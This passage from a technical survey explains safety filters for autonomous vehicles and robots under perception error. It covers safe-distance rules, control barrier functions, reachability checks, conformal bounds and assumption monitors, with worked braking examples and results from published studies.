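| 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 m/s | 48.3 m |

Reducing the risk by a factor of a million adds less than 6 m, but the last row assumes that the normal distribution still holds more than five standard deviations from its mean. If there is even a 0.1% chance that the tracker has mistaken a stationary object for a moving car, a threshold of 10⁻⁷ requires about 54 m, the same distance as for a stationary obstacle. At very low thresholds, the envelope therefore depends mainly on rare gross errors like this one, and ordinary measurement noise has little effect.

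No simple formula gives E when there are several road users with uncertain positions and speeds. Bernhard and colleagues instead find it by repeated worst-case analysis, with a threshold on the cumulative probability that the true envelope is larger. In the highway-merge simulation, they compared the method with several baseline safety architectures, and the balance between safety and performance also depended on how uncertain perception was. The threshold connects the requirements for perception and planning, which developers usually specify separately.

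A threshold can also apply to each obstacle separately. In *Spatiotemporal Tubes for Probabilistic Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Task in Uncertain Dynamic Environment*, Upadhyay, Das and Jagtap (2025) let the user set a minimum probability of avoiding each one. The controller keeps the robot inside a moving ball, and a formula steers the ball away from an obstacle once the probability of avoiding it falls below a chosen level. The controller needs neither an optimisation step nor an exact model of the robot's motion. They tested it on simulated and real mobile robots, a simulated drone and a real seven-joint robot arm.

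The guarantee holds for one obstacle at one moment. With ten obstacles and a 99% avoidance probability for each, the probability of avoiding them all could be as low as 90% at that moment and lower over a whole run. The method also assumes that obstacle positions follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, that obstacle sizes are known exactly, and that after some time the obstacles leave the ball enough room. A crowd that closes in on the robot violates the last assumption.

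### Control barrier functions

A safe-distance rule says whether a state is acceptable. A control barrier function also limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set, together with a condition on its rate of change:

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) The margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left, so it never falls faster than an exponential curve and never becomes negative. For h to qualify, some action must satisfy the condition in every safe state.

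In the stopping example, the state is the distance d and the speed v, and the action u is the acceleration. The unused stopping distance is a suitable barrier function:

h = d − 0.5v − v²/10.

Since the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u,

dh/dt = −v − (0.5 + v/5)u,

and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ (γh − v)/(0.5 + v/5).

At d = 42 m and v = 15 m/s, h is 12 m. With γ = 1 per second, the limit is u ≤ −0.86 m/s², so the vehicle must already brake gently. With γ = 2 per second, it may still accelerate at up to 2.57 m/s² but will have to brake harder later. When h = 0, the required braking is 5v/(v + 2.5), which is always below the 5 m/s² available.

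The distance alone would not work as h. Braking changes the speed immediately but the distance only later, so u would not appear in the condition.

Like the speed-limit filter in the first section, a filter based on h chooses the permitted action closest to the planner's proposal. If the planner proposes to hold 15 m/s, the filter substitutes braking at 0.86 m/s². For one barrier function, finding this action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every control cycle.

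### The extra margin for measurement error

The controller has only an estimate of the state, so an action that satisfies the condition at the estimate may violate it at the true state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin to the condition, large enough to cover any estimation error up to a bound ε.

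The rate of change of h has a part that occurs whatever the controller does, written L_f h, and a part L_g h · u that depends on the action. In the example, L_f h = −v and L_g h = −(0.5 + v/5). Let c(x, u) be the amount by which action u satisfies the barrier condition in state x:

c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + γh(x).

Suppose the estimate x̂ is within ε of the true state x. Let K_f, K_h and K_g limit how much L_f h, γh and L_g h can change per unit of change in the state. Then replacing x̂ with x changes c by at most ε(K_f + K_h + K_g|u|). The true state therefore satisfies the condition if

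c(x̂, u) ≥ ε(K_f + K_h + K_g|u|).

The right-hand side is the extra margin. It is zero when the estimate is exact and grows with the size of the action, because an error in the state also makes the effect of a strong action less certain.

If only the distance is uncertain, the margin is γε, because neither L_f h nor L_g h depends on distance. This has the same effect as moving the obstacle ε metres nearer. With the camera's 12 m error, the margin uses up all the unused stopping distance, and the vehicle must brake at 4.3 m/s².

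An error in speed is more complicated. Suppose the distance is exactly 42 m and the speed estimate of 15 m/s is accurate to within 0.5 m/s.

| Treatment of the speed error | Required braking |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.86 m/s² |
| Exact worst case | 1.47 m/s² |
| Extra margin, constants valid up to 30 m/s | 1.99 m/s² |

The exact worst case is less strict because it covers only speeds between 14.5 and 15.5 m/s. The margin uses constants that hold over the vehicle's full speed range, and an error has a much larger effect at 30 m/s than at 15 m/s. Engineers accept this extra caution because the condition remains easy to optimise over, even for systems with many state variables.

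### When no action satisfies the condition

With measurement error, a valid barrier function may no longer leave any permitted action. The best possible action changes h in the helpful direction at a rate of |L_g h| per unit of effort, while the margin grows by K_g ε per unit. If |L_g h| is larger, enough effort will eventually satisfy the condition. If it is not, more effort doesn't help, and the system has to be safe without any action. No action satisfies the condition when both of these hold:

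- |L_g h(x̂)| ≤ K_g ε;
- L_f h(x̂) + γh(x̂) < ε(K_f + K_h).

This result assumes that the controller can apply as much effort as it likes. Real brakes have a limit, so the condition fails sooner. In the example with a distance error only, braking at 5 m/s² satisfies it as long as

γ(h − ε) ≥ −2.5.

At 42 m and 15 m/s with γ = 1, this allows a distance error of up to 14.5 m. If the camera's error bound widens to 20 m, the condition requires braking at 6.6 m/s², which is more than the vehicle can deliver. The vehicle should still brake as hard as it can, but the filter's guarantee no longer holds.

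Designers often add a slack variable, which allows the optimisation to violate the condition at a high penalty. The solver then always returns an action, but as Dean and colleagues acknowledge, that action may not keep the system safe. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* tries to keep the set of permitted actions from becoming empty. It adds a second barrier function for the volume of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. If that volume stays positive, the set never becomes empty, even when several obstacles impose conditions at once.

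Dean and colleagues also use the inequality in reverse, to calculate how much perception error each state can tolerate. The result resembles a perception contract and also shows where to collect training data. In their model of learning, part of the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples from nearby states. A state that tolerates half as much error therefore needs about four times as many nearby examples, or more if the rest of the error is large.

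Their test used a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and pitch. In the camera test with the robust filter, the largest error was 0.201, just above the assumed 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run, even though the Segway stayed safe.

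The theorem has other conditions that are hard to meet on a road. It assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely, which is false when a van hides a pedestrian in the image. In the Segway test, the constants came from samples on a grid, so they could be too small between the grid points. The barrier condition also has to hold continuously, but if the controller updates 20 times a second, a car at 15 m/s travels 0.75 m between updates.

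### Checking the fallback with reachable sets

A reachability check asks whether the system could still use its fallback after taking the proposed action. Let R(t) be all positions that the vehicle could occupy at time t if it takes the action for one control cycle and then follows the fallback. Let O(t) be all positions that obstacles could occupy by then. Both start from the combined bound. The system permits the action if

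R(t) and O(t) have no point in common at any t from 0 to T,

and if the vehicle is at time T in a state where it can remain safely, such as standing still.

Suppose the vehicle drives at 15 m/s, the obstacle is at least 44 m away and it may approach at up to 3 m/s. The control cycle is 0.5 s, and the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². The planner considers two actions:

| Proposed action for 0.5 s | Vehicle stops after | Nearest obstacle position by then | Result |
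|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 15 m/s | 30.0 m, 3.5 s | 33.5 m | Permitted |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 33.4 m, 3.7 s | 32.9 m | Rejected |

The check uses the timing as well as the position of everything involved, so it can permit a vehicle to pass through a place that a pedestrian could reach only later. The same calculation covers the hidden road users discussed earlier. The check also works for fallbacks other than braking, such as a lane change.

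The result depends on the chosen fallback. If the fallback is braking, an action fails the check when braking would not avoid the obstacle, even if steering would. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability removes this dependence by calculating every state from which some sequence of actions avoids a collision. On a grid, however, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a model with four variables has 100 million grid points, and a drone model with twelve has 10²⁴.

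### A library of fallbacks

Kim and colleagues combine reachability with barrier functions in their 2026 method, which simulates many fallbacks in every control cycle. For each fallback policy π, it records the smallest margin along the predicted path:

H_π(x) = minimum of h over the next T seconds under π.

The filter discards every policy whose path leaves the perceived safe region and treats H_π as a barrier function for each remaining policy π. It then selects the policy that leaves the largest set of permitted actions and applies the action in that set closest to the planner's. The library also includes the planner's own policy, so the filter need not interfere with a safe plan just because the emergency manoeuvres are unsuitable.

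They tested it in four simulated tasks with 100 trials each. They counted a failure when there was a collision or when the method had no feasible action.

| Task | Failures with the library | Failures with the best single fallback | Mean computing time with the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a hospital corridor | 12% | 86% | 8.0 ms |
| Car on black ice | 0% | 14% | 5.9 ms |
| Drone in a warehouse, simplified motion | 0% | 68% | 23.4 ms |
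| Drone among 48 obstacles, full motion | 0% | 1% | 2.5 ms |

Braking is not always a fallback. In the corridor, stretchers that filled the usable width came towards the robot faster than it could drive, so it could neither stop nor retreat. It had to enter a side room, and the library contained policies for doing so. On the black ice, friction dropped to a quarter of its normal value. That would limit braking in the stopping example to about 2.5 m/s² and increase the stopping distance at 15 m/s from 30 to 53 m. Filters that could only brake failed in 62% to 78% of the trials.

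The rule for choosing among the fallbacks mattered as much as having several. Kim and colleagues also tested a version that always chose the fallback requiring the smallest immediate change to the planner's action, and it failed in 96% of the corridor trials and 34% of those on ice. Interfering as little as possible now can leave too little time or space for an evasive manoeuvre later. An older method with several fallbacks had no failures on ice, but it took an average of 494 ms per step, during which a car at 10 m/s travels about 5 m.

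Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The general guarantee also covers only the simulated horizon, which was 3 s on ice. A path that is safe for 3 s may lead to a state where every fallback fails the next check. If that happens, the method applies the fallback with the largest margin, without a guarantee. Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety only for fallbacks that end in a set of states the system can stay in, and only while the obstacles' limits and the vehicle's dynamics do not change.

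The physical experiments did not test the method's assumption that the perceived safe region is valid. A small rover drove among three walking people for three minutes while a motion-capture system supplied everyone's position. A real drone avoided simulated obstacles.

Adding perception error to the method is simple in principle. If h is the distance to the nearest obstacle and positions may be wrong by 0.3 m, every predicted margin shrinks by 0.3 m, so the library needs to be finer. Kim and colleagues prove that if some manoeuvre clears all obstacles by 0.5 m, any library with a path within 0.5 m of it contains a safe manoeuvre. With 0.3 m of perception error, the path has to be within 0.2 m. In the warehouse, increasing the number of directions from 4 to 64 reduced failures from 8% to zero and raised the computing time by about 70%.

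### What each method costs and assumes

| | Safe-distance rule | Barrier function | Reachability check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per cycle | One formula for each road user | A small optimisation problem | A simulation or set calculation over the whole fallback |
| Main source of excess caution | Assumes the hardest braking ahead and ignores steering | Uses one margin for easy and difficult states, and acts before the edge | Possible positions spread over time, and the fallback may be a poor choice |
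| Guarantee assumes | Everyone stays within the assumed braking limits and rules | An accurate motion model and near-continuous control | Limits on obstacle motion, and a fallback that performs as modelled |

All three also need a valid combined bound, and their own calculations cannot show that the bound is wrong. A safe-distance rule is the easiest to inspect, since an engineer can check the 40.3 m by hand. For a car following another in its lane, the more elaborate methods add little. They are more useful where steering is an option, several obstacles move at once or the machine cannot simply stop, as with a fixed-wing aircraft.

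### Too much caution

If a system permits only actions that are safe in every plausible scene, it may have no permitted action. Suppose a vehicle is on a level crossing. In one plausible scene, a pedestrian stands just beyond the tracks, so the vehicle must stop. In another, a train is approaching, so the vehicle must drive on. The worst-case rule gives no way to choose between stopping and driving on, but a system with probabilities and estimates of harm could choose the less risky action. RSS handles some situations of this kind by prescribing a "proper response" for when the distance is already unsafe, usually to brake until it is safe again.

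More often, the envelope permits some actions but makes the vehicle impractical. Czarnecki notes that a vehicle following RSS drives more conservatively than people do, for example when merging. If all cars travel at 20 m/s, the RSS formula requires a vehicle 4.5 m long to keep 29.4 m from the car in front and leave 29.4 m for the car behind, so it needs a gap of about 63 m. If it knows each of the other cars' speeds only to within 2 m/s, it needs about 78 m. In dense traffic, it may wait a long time for a gap that long.

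Some of this caution comes from fixed parameters. In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wu and colleagues criticise RSS for ignoring perception risk and for not adapting its parameters to the situation, and they propose a version that accounts for perception risk and adapts its parameters. Adapting can shorten the required distance, but it makes the envelope depend on recognising the situation correctly. In the basic case, a vehicle that mistakes a wet road for a dry one and assumes braking at 5 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² keeps 11 m too little distance.

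A system can also be too cautious because it reacts to errors that don't affect the planned path. At 15 m/s the vehicle in the stopping example needs 30 m to stop, so it makes no difference whether an obstacle is 90 or 150 m away. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses this idea to decide whether a perception failure warrants a safety manoeuvre. When a monitor detects a failure, the method constructs an alternative plausible scene and compares the risk of the current plan in that scene with its risk in the perceived one. A small error in the vehicle's lane may require immediate braking, even though a large one behind a barrier may not affect the risk. The method compares risks only after the monitor detects a failure, so an undetected failure leads to no extra caution.

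## Checking during operation that the bounds still hold

In the stopping example, the camera's 12 m error bound comes from 19 old images. It stays at 12 m when the vehicle drives into fog or somebody scratches the lens, because the formula contains nothing about current conditions. An envelope built on this bound can then permit a dangerous speed without any sign of a fault. Engineers can enlarge the bound in advance or correct it from errors observed during operation. They can also have the system monitor the assumptions behind the bound and switch to a fallback when one looks false.

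### Where the conformal argument breaks

Split conformal prediction uses exchangeability only to claim that a new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among itself and the 19 calibration errors. Suppose fog makes every camera error 1.5 times as large. An error then exceeds the 12 m bound whenever the same scene in clear air would have given an error above 8 m. Five of the 19 calibration errors are above 8 m, so a new error ranks last, and falls outside the interval, about a quarter of the time instead of 5%.

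An unfamiliar place has the same effect if its buildings or road users look different from those in the calibration images. An attack on the sensors is worse because someone who can send false lidar returns will choose the ones that cause large errors. The new error can then be larger than all the calibration errors every time, and more ordinary calibration data won't help.

A system can also cause the shift itself. Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem for stationary chairs by scoring every position in a room at once, but pedestrians are harder because they react to the vehicle. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car whose acceleration changes a pedestrian's decision to cross. The planner needs a bound on the pedestrian's path before it can choose the car's speed, but the path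 depends on the speed.

### Enlarging the bound for an assumed shift

Robust conformal methods assume a maximum shift and enlarge the bound to cover it. If engineers can justify assuming that fog adds at most 3 m to any camera error, a bound of 15 m keeps the miss probability at 5%. The interval around a reading of 42 m becomes [27, 57] m, and the top speed falls from 15.0 to 14.1 m/s. If fog adds 5 m instead, the guarantee no longer applies.

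The assumption can also concern how often situations occur. If no kind of image becomes more than three times as common as in calibration, the miss rate at most triples. In the earlier weather example, the bound failed on 1% of clear images and 41% of rainy ones. If the share of rainy images rises from 10% to 30%, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 13%, within the limit of 15%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% after a threefold increase, engineers would calibrate for 1.67%. The guarantee does not cover kinds of images that never appeared in calibration, because any increase from zero exceeds a factor of three.

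Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a robust bound to break the circle between car and pedestrian. Their method starts with a plan that keeps a generous radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path. The car executes this plan many times, and the recorded paths give a conformal radius q, which is valid for that plan only. A new plan with a smaller radius would change the pedestrian's behaviour, so the method adds the largest change it could cause. Let κ be the most that the pedestrian's path can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius then has to satisfy

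r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r|.

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation of a drone flying among five others, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The formula gives a new radius of (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. Setting the radius to 1.31 m immediately would have ignored how the other drones would react to the new plan. After five rounds, the radius was about 1 m.

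The second test simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, with a predictor that ignored this reaction. The robust method met the 90% coverage target in every round, while its radius shrank to about 0.78 m. A version that recalibrated after each round but left out the extra term had almost no coverage in the early rounds. Two others kept a radius of about 0.54 m from their first calibration, and their coverage also fell to near zero. Low coverage does not imply collisions here, because the pedestrian's unpredicted movement was away from the car. In the drone test, all the methods avoided collisions in every run, including those without the extra term. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones' training in collision avoidance.

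The safety guarantee depends on κ, and hence on a limit to how strongly people react to the vehicle. The paper allows this limit to be estimated from data, but the estimate may be too low for an unusually nervous pedestrian. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ below 1/3, so the proof doesn't cover the drone test, although the radius did settle there. The method also needs hundreds of repetitions of each plan (200 for the drones and 1,000 for the car), which might be possible for a shuttle on a fixed route but hardly for a car in a new town.

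### Correcting the bound after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about the size of the shift. It replaces the fixed α in the rank formula with a working value α(t) and changes that value after every decision:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the true value was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, and γ is a step size that the designer chooses. A miss lowers α(t), which widens the next interval, while a hit raises α(t) slightly.

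Take a target of 10%, γ = 0.05, the 19 calibration errors and a constant camera reading of 42 m. A hit raises α(t) by 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.5 percentage points, and a miss lowers it by 0.05 · 0.9 = 4.5 points. (Real implementations usually add each new error to the calibration set, but here the set stays fixed.)

| Decision | α(t) | Error bound | Top speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.7 m | 15.4 m/s | Hit |
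| 2 | 10.5% | 10.7 m | 15.4 m/s | Miss |
| 3 | 6.0% | 12.0 m | 15.0 m/s | Miss |
| 4 | 1.5% | unbounded | 0 m/s | Hit |
| 5 | 2.0% | unbounded | 0 m/s | Hit |
| 11 | 5.0% | 12.0 m | 15.0 m/s | – |

From decision 4 to decision 10, the interval contains every possible distance, so it cannot miss the true one, and α(t) recovers by half a point at each decision. The vehicle makes ten decisions a second, so it brakes for 0.7 s and may then resume.

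The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T decisions:

share of misses = α + (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT).

The working value α(t) cannot drift far. If it reaches zero, the interval is unbounded, so no decision can be a miss and α(t) can only rise. If it reaches 1, the interval is empty, so every decision is a miss and α(t) can only fall. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. With the numbers above, it is at most about 2.9/T, so after 300 decisions (30 seconds) the miss rate cannot exceed 11%. This holds for any sequence of errors, even one an attacker chooses.

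It does not cover the next decision, however. If the camera reads 42 m at decision 2 but the obstacle is at 28 m, a vehicle travelling at 15.4 m/s will crash because it needs over 31 m to stop, and a wider interval at decision 3 comes too late. The rule also raises the miss rate to its target when conditions are easy. After 20 hits in a row, or two seconds on a clear road, α(t) has risen from 10% to 20% and the error bound has shrunk from 10.7 to 8.9 m, so the vehicle enters the fog with a narrower bound.

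The rule is impractical for very small target miss rates. One miss lowers α(t) by about γ, and each hit raises it by only γα, so recovery takes about 1/α decisions. For a target of one in a million, recovery takes about 28 hours at ten decisions a second, and the interval is unbounded for nearly all of that time.

The system also has to learn the true value soon after each decision. It can check a forecast of where a pedestrian will be in half a second by observing the pedestrian at that time. Checking an estimated distance to an obstacle requires a more accurate measurement, which may never arrive. Most robotics applications therefore adapt to prediction errors and treat the perceived positions as correct.

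### Crowd navigation and learned safety filters

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies a variant of the rule to a robot that walks through crowds. A neural network forecasts each pedestrian's position at each of the next 12 time steps, with a separate error bound for each step. When the pedestrians reach their new positions, the software compares the forecast errors with the bounds it issued with the forecasts. It then corrects its bounds using both the latest misses and their running total, as an ordinary industrial controller does.

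Earlier planners of this kind treated the error bounds as hard constraints, so the planning problem often had no solution when the bounds grew. Guo and colleagues separate planning from checking. Their planner penalizes paths that come close to people but always returns a path. A separate check accepts that path only if, at all 12 steps, its predicted clearance from every tracked pedestrian is at least the required clearance plus the error bound. If the path fails, the robot applies the same check to a small library of manoeuvres, such as holding position, slowing down or braking in a turn. If none passes, the robot brakes within its acceleration limit and records that it had no certified action.

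These records appear in the guarantee. Over a long run,

share of steps with too little clearance ≤ δ + r_T + share with an untracked pedestrian + share with no certified action,

where δ is the target miss rate and r_T is a start-up term. If δ is 10%, the tracker loses somebody in 2% of steps and no action passes in another 5%, the limit is 17% plus r_T. The start-up term falls only in proportion to 1/log T, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

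The main tests were simulations in a 10 m by 10 m area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians and three patterns of movement, with ten trials for each combination. In every combination, the robot using CoCoNav reached its goal in at least eight of the ten trials and collided in at most one. With 12 people crossing the robot's path, two planners without conformal bounds reached the goal in only 10% of trials. An earlier planner that used adaptive conformal bounds as hard constraints had few collisions but was often too slow. Against a flow of eight people, it took an average of 102 s, compared with 39 s for CoCoNav, and never arrived within the time limit.

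With ten trials per combination, even zero collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. In a separate comparison with eight pedestrians moving in all directions, CoCoNav reached the goal in every trial but collided in 20% of them, so the trials counted as successes included some with collisions. The published results also don't show how often no action passed the check, which makes the guarantee hard to evaluate for these trials. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration does not account for errors in perceiving the pedestrians' current positions.

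In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adapt when a safety filter takes over. Their filter is based on a learned version of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, in which a network uses a camera image to assign a safety value to each possible action. The value is positive if the system should still be able to avoid obstacles after that action. An ordinary filter hands control to a learned safe policy when the value falls below a fixed threshold. The adaptive filter, ACoFi, compares each predicted value with an updated one after the next image arrives. It counts only overestimates as errors and adds a conformal bound on them to the threshold.

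In one test, a simulated car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. A step counted as unsafe if the learned safety value was negative. The results are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 20% | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
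| ACoFi, α = 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

At α = 20%, ACoFi took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed filter and reached as many goals. Both filters reached fewer than half as many goals as the unfiltered controller. In a simpler test, Huriot and colleagues trained the network on a car with constant speed, then varied the speed and steering at random. ACoFi reduced unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps, a much smaller improvement.

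This design's weakness is that the updated value comes largely from the same network as the prediction. If the network fails to detect an obstacle in both images, the two values agree and the threshold doesn't change. The error doesn't show up in the measured "unsafe steps" either, because the network's own values define them.

Both methods treat a narrow miss and a disastrous one alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace err(t) with

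err(t) · (1 + βc(t)),

where c(t) is the cost of any safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how much it counts. With α = 10%, γ = 0.05 and β = 4, a harmless miss lowers the working value by 4.5 points, and a miss with the worst possible violation lowers it by 24.5 points. In the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most α and the average cost at most α/β, here 0.025.

Wu and colleagues tested the new rule on four simulated systems whose tasks rewarded leaving the safe set. On Mountain Car with α = 10%, the standard adaptive rule violated the constraint in 5.98% of steps and the new rule in 1.53%. Much of this gain seems to come from the extra penalty making the new rule more cautious overall at the same α. With α = 1%, the standard rule violated the constraint in only 0.89% of steps, with a lower average cost and slightly better task performance than the new rule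 at 10%. Designers should therefore compare the two rules at equal violation rates.

The three methods respond differently when they have no certified action. CoCoNav brakes and counts the event. After too many errors, ACoFi sets its margin to infinity and hands control to the learned safe policy, which Huriot and colleagues say they do not certify. Wu and colleagues assume that a recovery manoeuvre such as emergency braking or hovering always satisfies the constraint, and therefore that the problem never arises. That assumption fails for the robot described by Kim and colleagues, which could neither stop nor retreat in a hospital corridor.

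### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

When engineers have proved a system safe under explicit assumptions, they still need to check during operation that those assumptions hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) present a three-step method for this in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. First, they verify the system and write the conditions for safety as a logical formula, such as "A₁ and A₂". Then, for each assumption, they build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and they correct that estimate using recorded data. Finally, they combine the estimates according to the formula.

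For "A₁ and A₂" with confidences M₁ and M₂, the simplest combination is the product:

M = M₁ · M₂.

Multiplying confidences of 95% and 90% in the two assumptions gives a combined confidence of 85.5%. The analysis of this rule treats the assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues found this approximately true in their tests and call it conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure.

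A shared cause is dangerous for "A₁ or A₂", as with two redundant sensors. For "A₁ and A₂", it makes the product too cautious, just as it lowers the failure rate of an intersection of intervals.

A monitor with poor calibration is a danger with either formula. The usual measures of calibration error treat too much and too little confidence alike, but only too much is dangerous here. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore define a one-sided measure, the conservative calibration error:

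CCE = maximum over p of [p − P(A holds, given that the monitor reports p)].

If the assumption holds in only 80% of the cases where a monitor reports 95% confidence, the CCE is at least 15 percentage points. A monitor that is never overconfident has a CCE of zero or less.

If the monitors' calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂, the probability that both assumptions hold when the product equals x is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). For errors of 5 percentage points each and a product of 90%, this lower bound is 72%. The bound is loose even for monitors with no calibration error, where a product of 50% guarantees a probability of only 25%. A vehicle that must be confident that both assumptions hold could therefore act only when the product is high.

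The first test, of 2,002 runs, used a version of Mountain Car in which the vehicle had to reach the hilltop within 110 steps. A₁ concerned the starting position and sensor noise. A₂ concerned the motion model and was false when the simulation used a hill 40% steeper. In the second test, of 194 runs, a simulated underwater vehicle followed a pipeline and had to stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 s. A₁ concerned the vehicle's current position and heading. A₂ again concerned the motion model and could fail because a fin had a 33% chance of jamming.

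The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The AUC is the probability that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Car: AUC | Car: CCE | Underwater: AUC | Underwater: CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| A₂ alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
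| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The product was better than either monitor alone but was still overconfident by 18 points in its worst range. Logistic regression, which learns how to weight the monitors, was less overconfident, but it needs recordings of both monitors and both assumptions together. With the product, separate teams can develop the monitors.

Ruchkin and colleagues then penalised overconfidence more heavily when they calibrated the monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the product's CCE fell from 0.18 to −0.08. For the car it hardly changed, because the monitor for A₂ became even more overconfident when it reported 90% or more. A controller would normally continue without a fallback in that range. The researchers suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

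A false assumption doesn't always lead to an accident, since the proof may assume more than the system needs to stay safe. When an assumption was false, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time. These low figures are good for the method, because the monitors would have raised many unnecessary alarms if most violations had been harmless.

### Estimating what a failure could cause

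*ReSonAte*, by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, estimates how often a hazard will lead to harm under current conditions. It uses bow-tie diagrams, a standard tool of hazard analysis. A threat on the left of the diagram, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, can lead to a central event, in this case approaching an obstruction at an unsafe speed, and then to a collision on the right. Barriers between these stages, such as the learned controller and a separate emergency braking system, may stop the sequence.

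In an ordinary bow-tie diagram, experts assign fixed probabilities, if any. Hartsell and colleagues make each barrier's chance of success depend on faults, the environment and the outputs of monitors. In their example, emergency braking works about 83% of the time in the lightest rain, about 5% in the heaviest, and never if the radar has failed. Suppose that a threat occurs once a minute and the learned controller handles 90% of threats. The expected collision rate is then 0.1 · 0.17 = 0.017 per minute in light rain and 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.095 per minute in heavy rain. (The rates are high because the simulation produces threats often.)

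This multiplication is valid only if the figures for each barrier already account for anything that affects both. If heavy rain also impairs the controller, its 90% has to be lowered too. To limit the amount of data needed, Hartsell and colleagues estimate the effect of each condition separately and then combine the effects, which could underestimate the risk when conditions make each other worse, such as rain at night. In 600 runs of the driving simulator CARLA, estimated risk correlated strongly with collisions. This shows that the estimates rank situations well, but not that a stated rate of 0.017 per minute is accurate. The calculation took 0.3 ms on average, plus the time for the monitors.

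The MIT method from the previous section, *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead assesses whether a failure matters to the current plan. Suppose a blurred camera places a parked car 5 m too far away, but a solid barrier separates that car from the vehicle's lane. Confidence composition would report lower confidence because the assumption about camera error is doubtful. Hartsell and colleagues would calculate a higher collision rate because the controller handles fewer threats when the image is blurred. Under the MIT method, the plan is equally safe wherever the car is behind the barrier, so the vehicle need not react. If the planner then proposes a route through a gap in the barrier, the same error may require braking.

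Comparing plans requires a fairly specific diagnosis, because the software has to construct the alternative scene. If a monitor reports only that the whole image looks unlike the training data, there may be too many alternatives to check. ReSonAte can use such an alarm directly. The rates it produces suit decisions that last for minutes, such as lowering the speed limit in rain or changing controllers, while comparing plans helps decide whether to brake now.

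### Switching to the fallback in time

An alarm is useful only if the fallback can still work. In the stopping example, let l be the lower end of the last bound that the system has good reason to trust. A vehicle that holds speed v towards a stationary obstacle must start the fallback within

t = (l − 0.5v − v²/10)/v

seconds of that measurement. With l = 45 m and v = 15 m/s, this is (45 − 30)/15 = 1.0 s. If l is 30 m, no time is left. The vehicle is already at the edge of its envelope, and any delay in noticing a perception failure could cause a collision.

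Designers therefore have to reserve distance for the delay before anything goes wrong. If the monitor and the switch together take τ seconds, the rule for normal driving becomes

(0.5 + τ)v + v²/10 ≤ l.

For τ = 0.5 s and l = 30 m, the top speed falls from 15.0 to 13.0 m/s. This reduced limit applies at all times, even if the monitor never raises an alarm.

A monitor can produce fewer false alarms if it waits longer before raising one. A monitor that checks ten times a second, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per check, raises 36 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three suspicious checks in a row would remove many of them, though not those with a lasting cause such as a low sun. The wait adds 0.2 s of delay, in which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 3 m. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 20 m during a one-second wait like the one in Uber's software before the Tempe crash.

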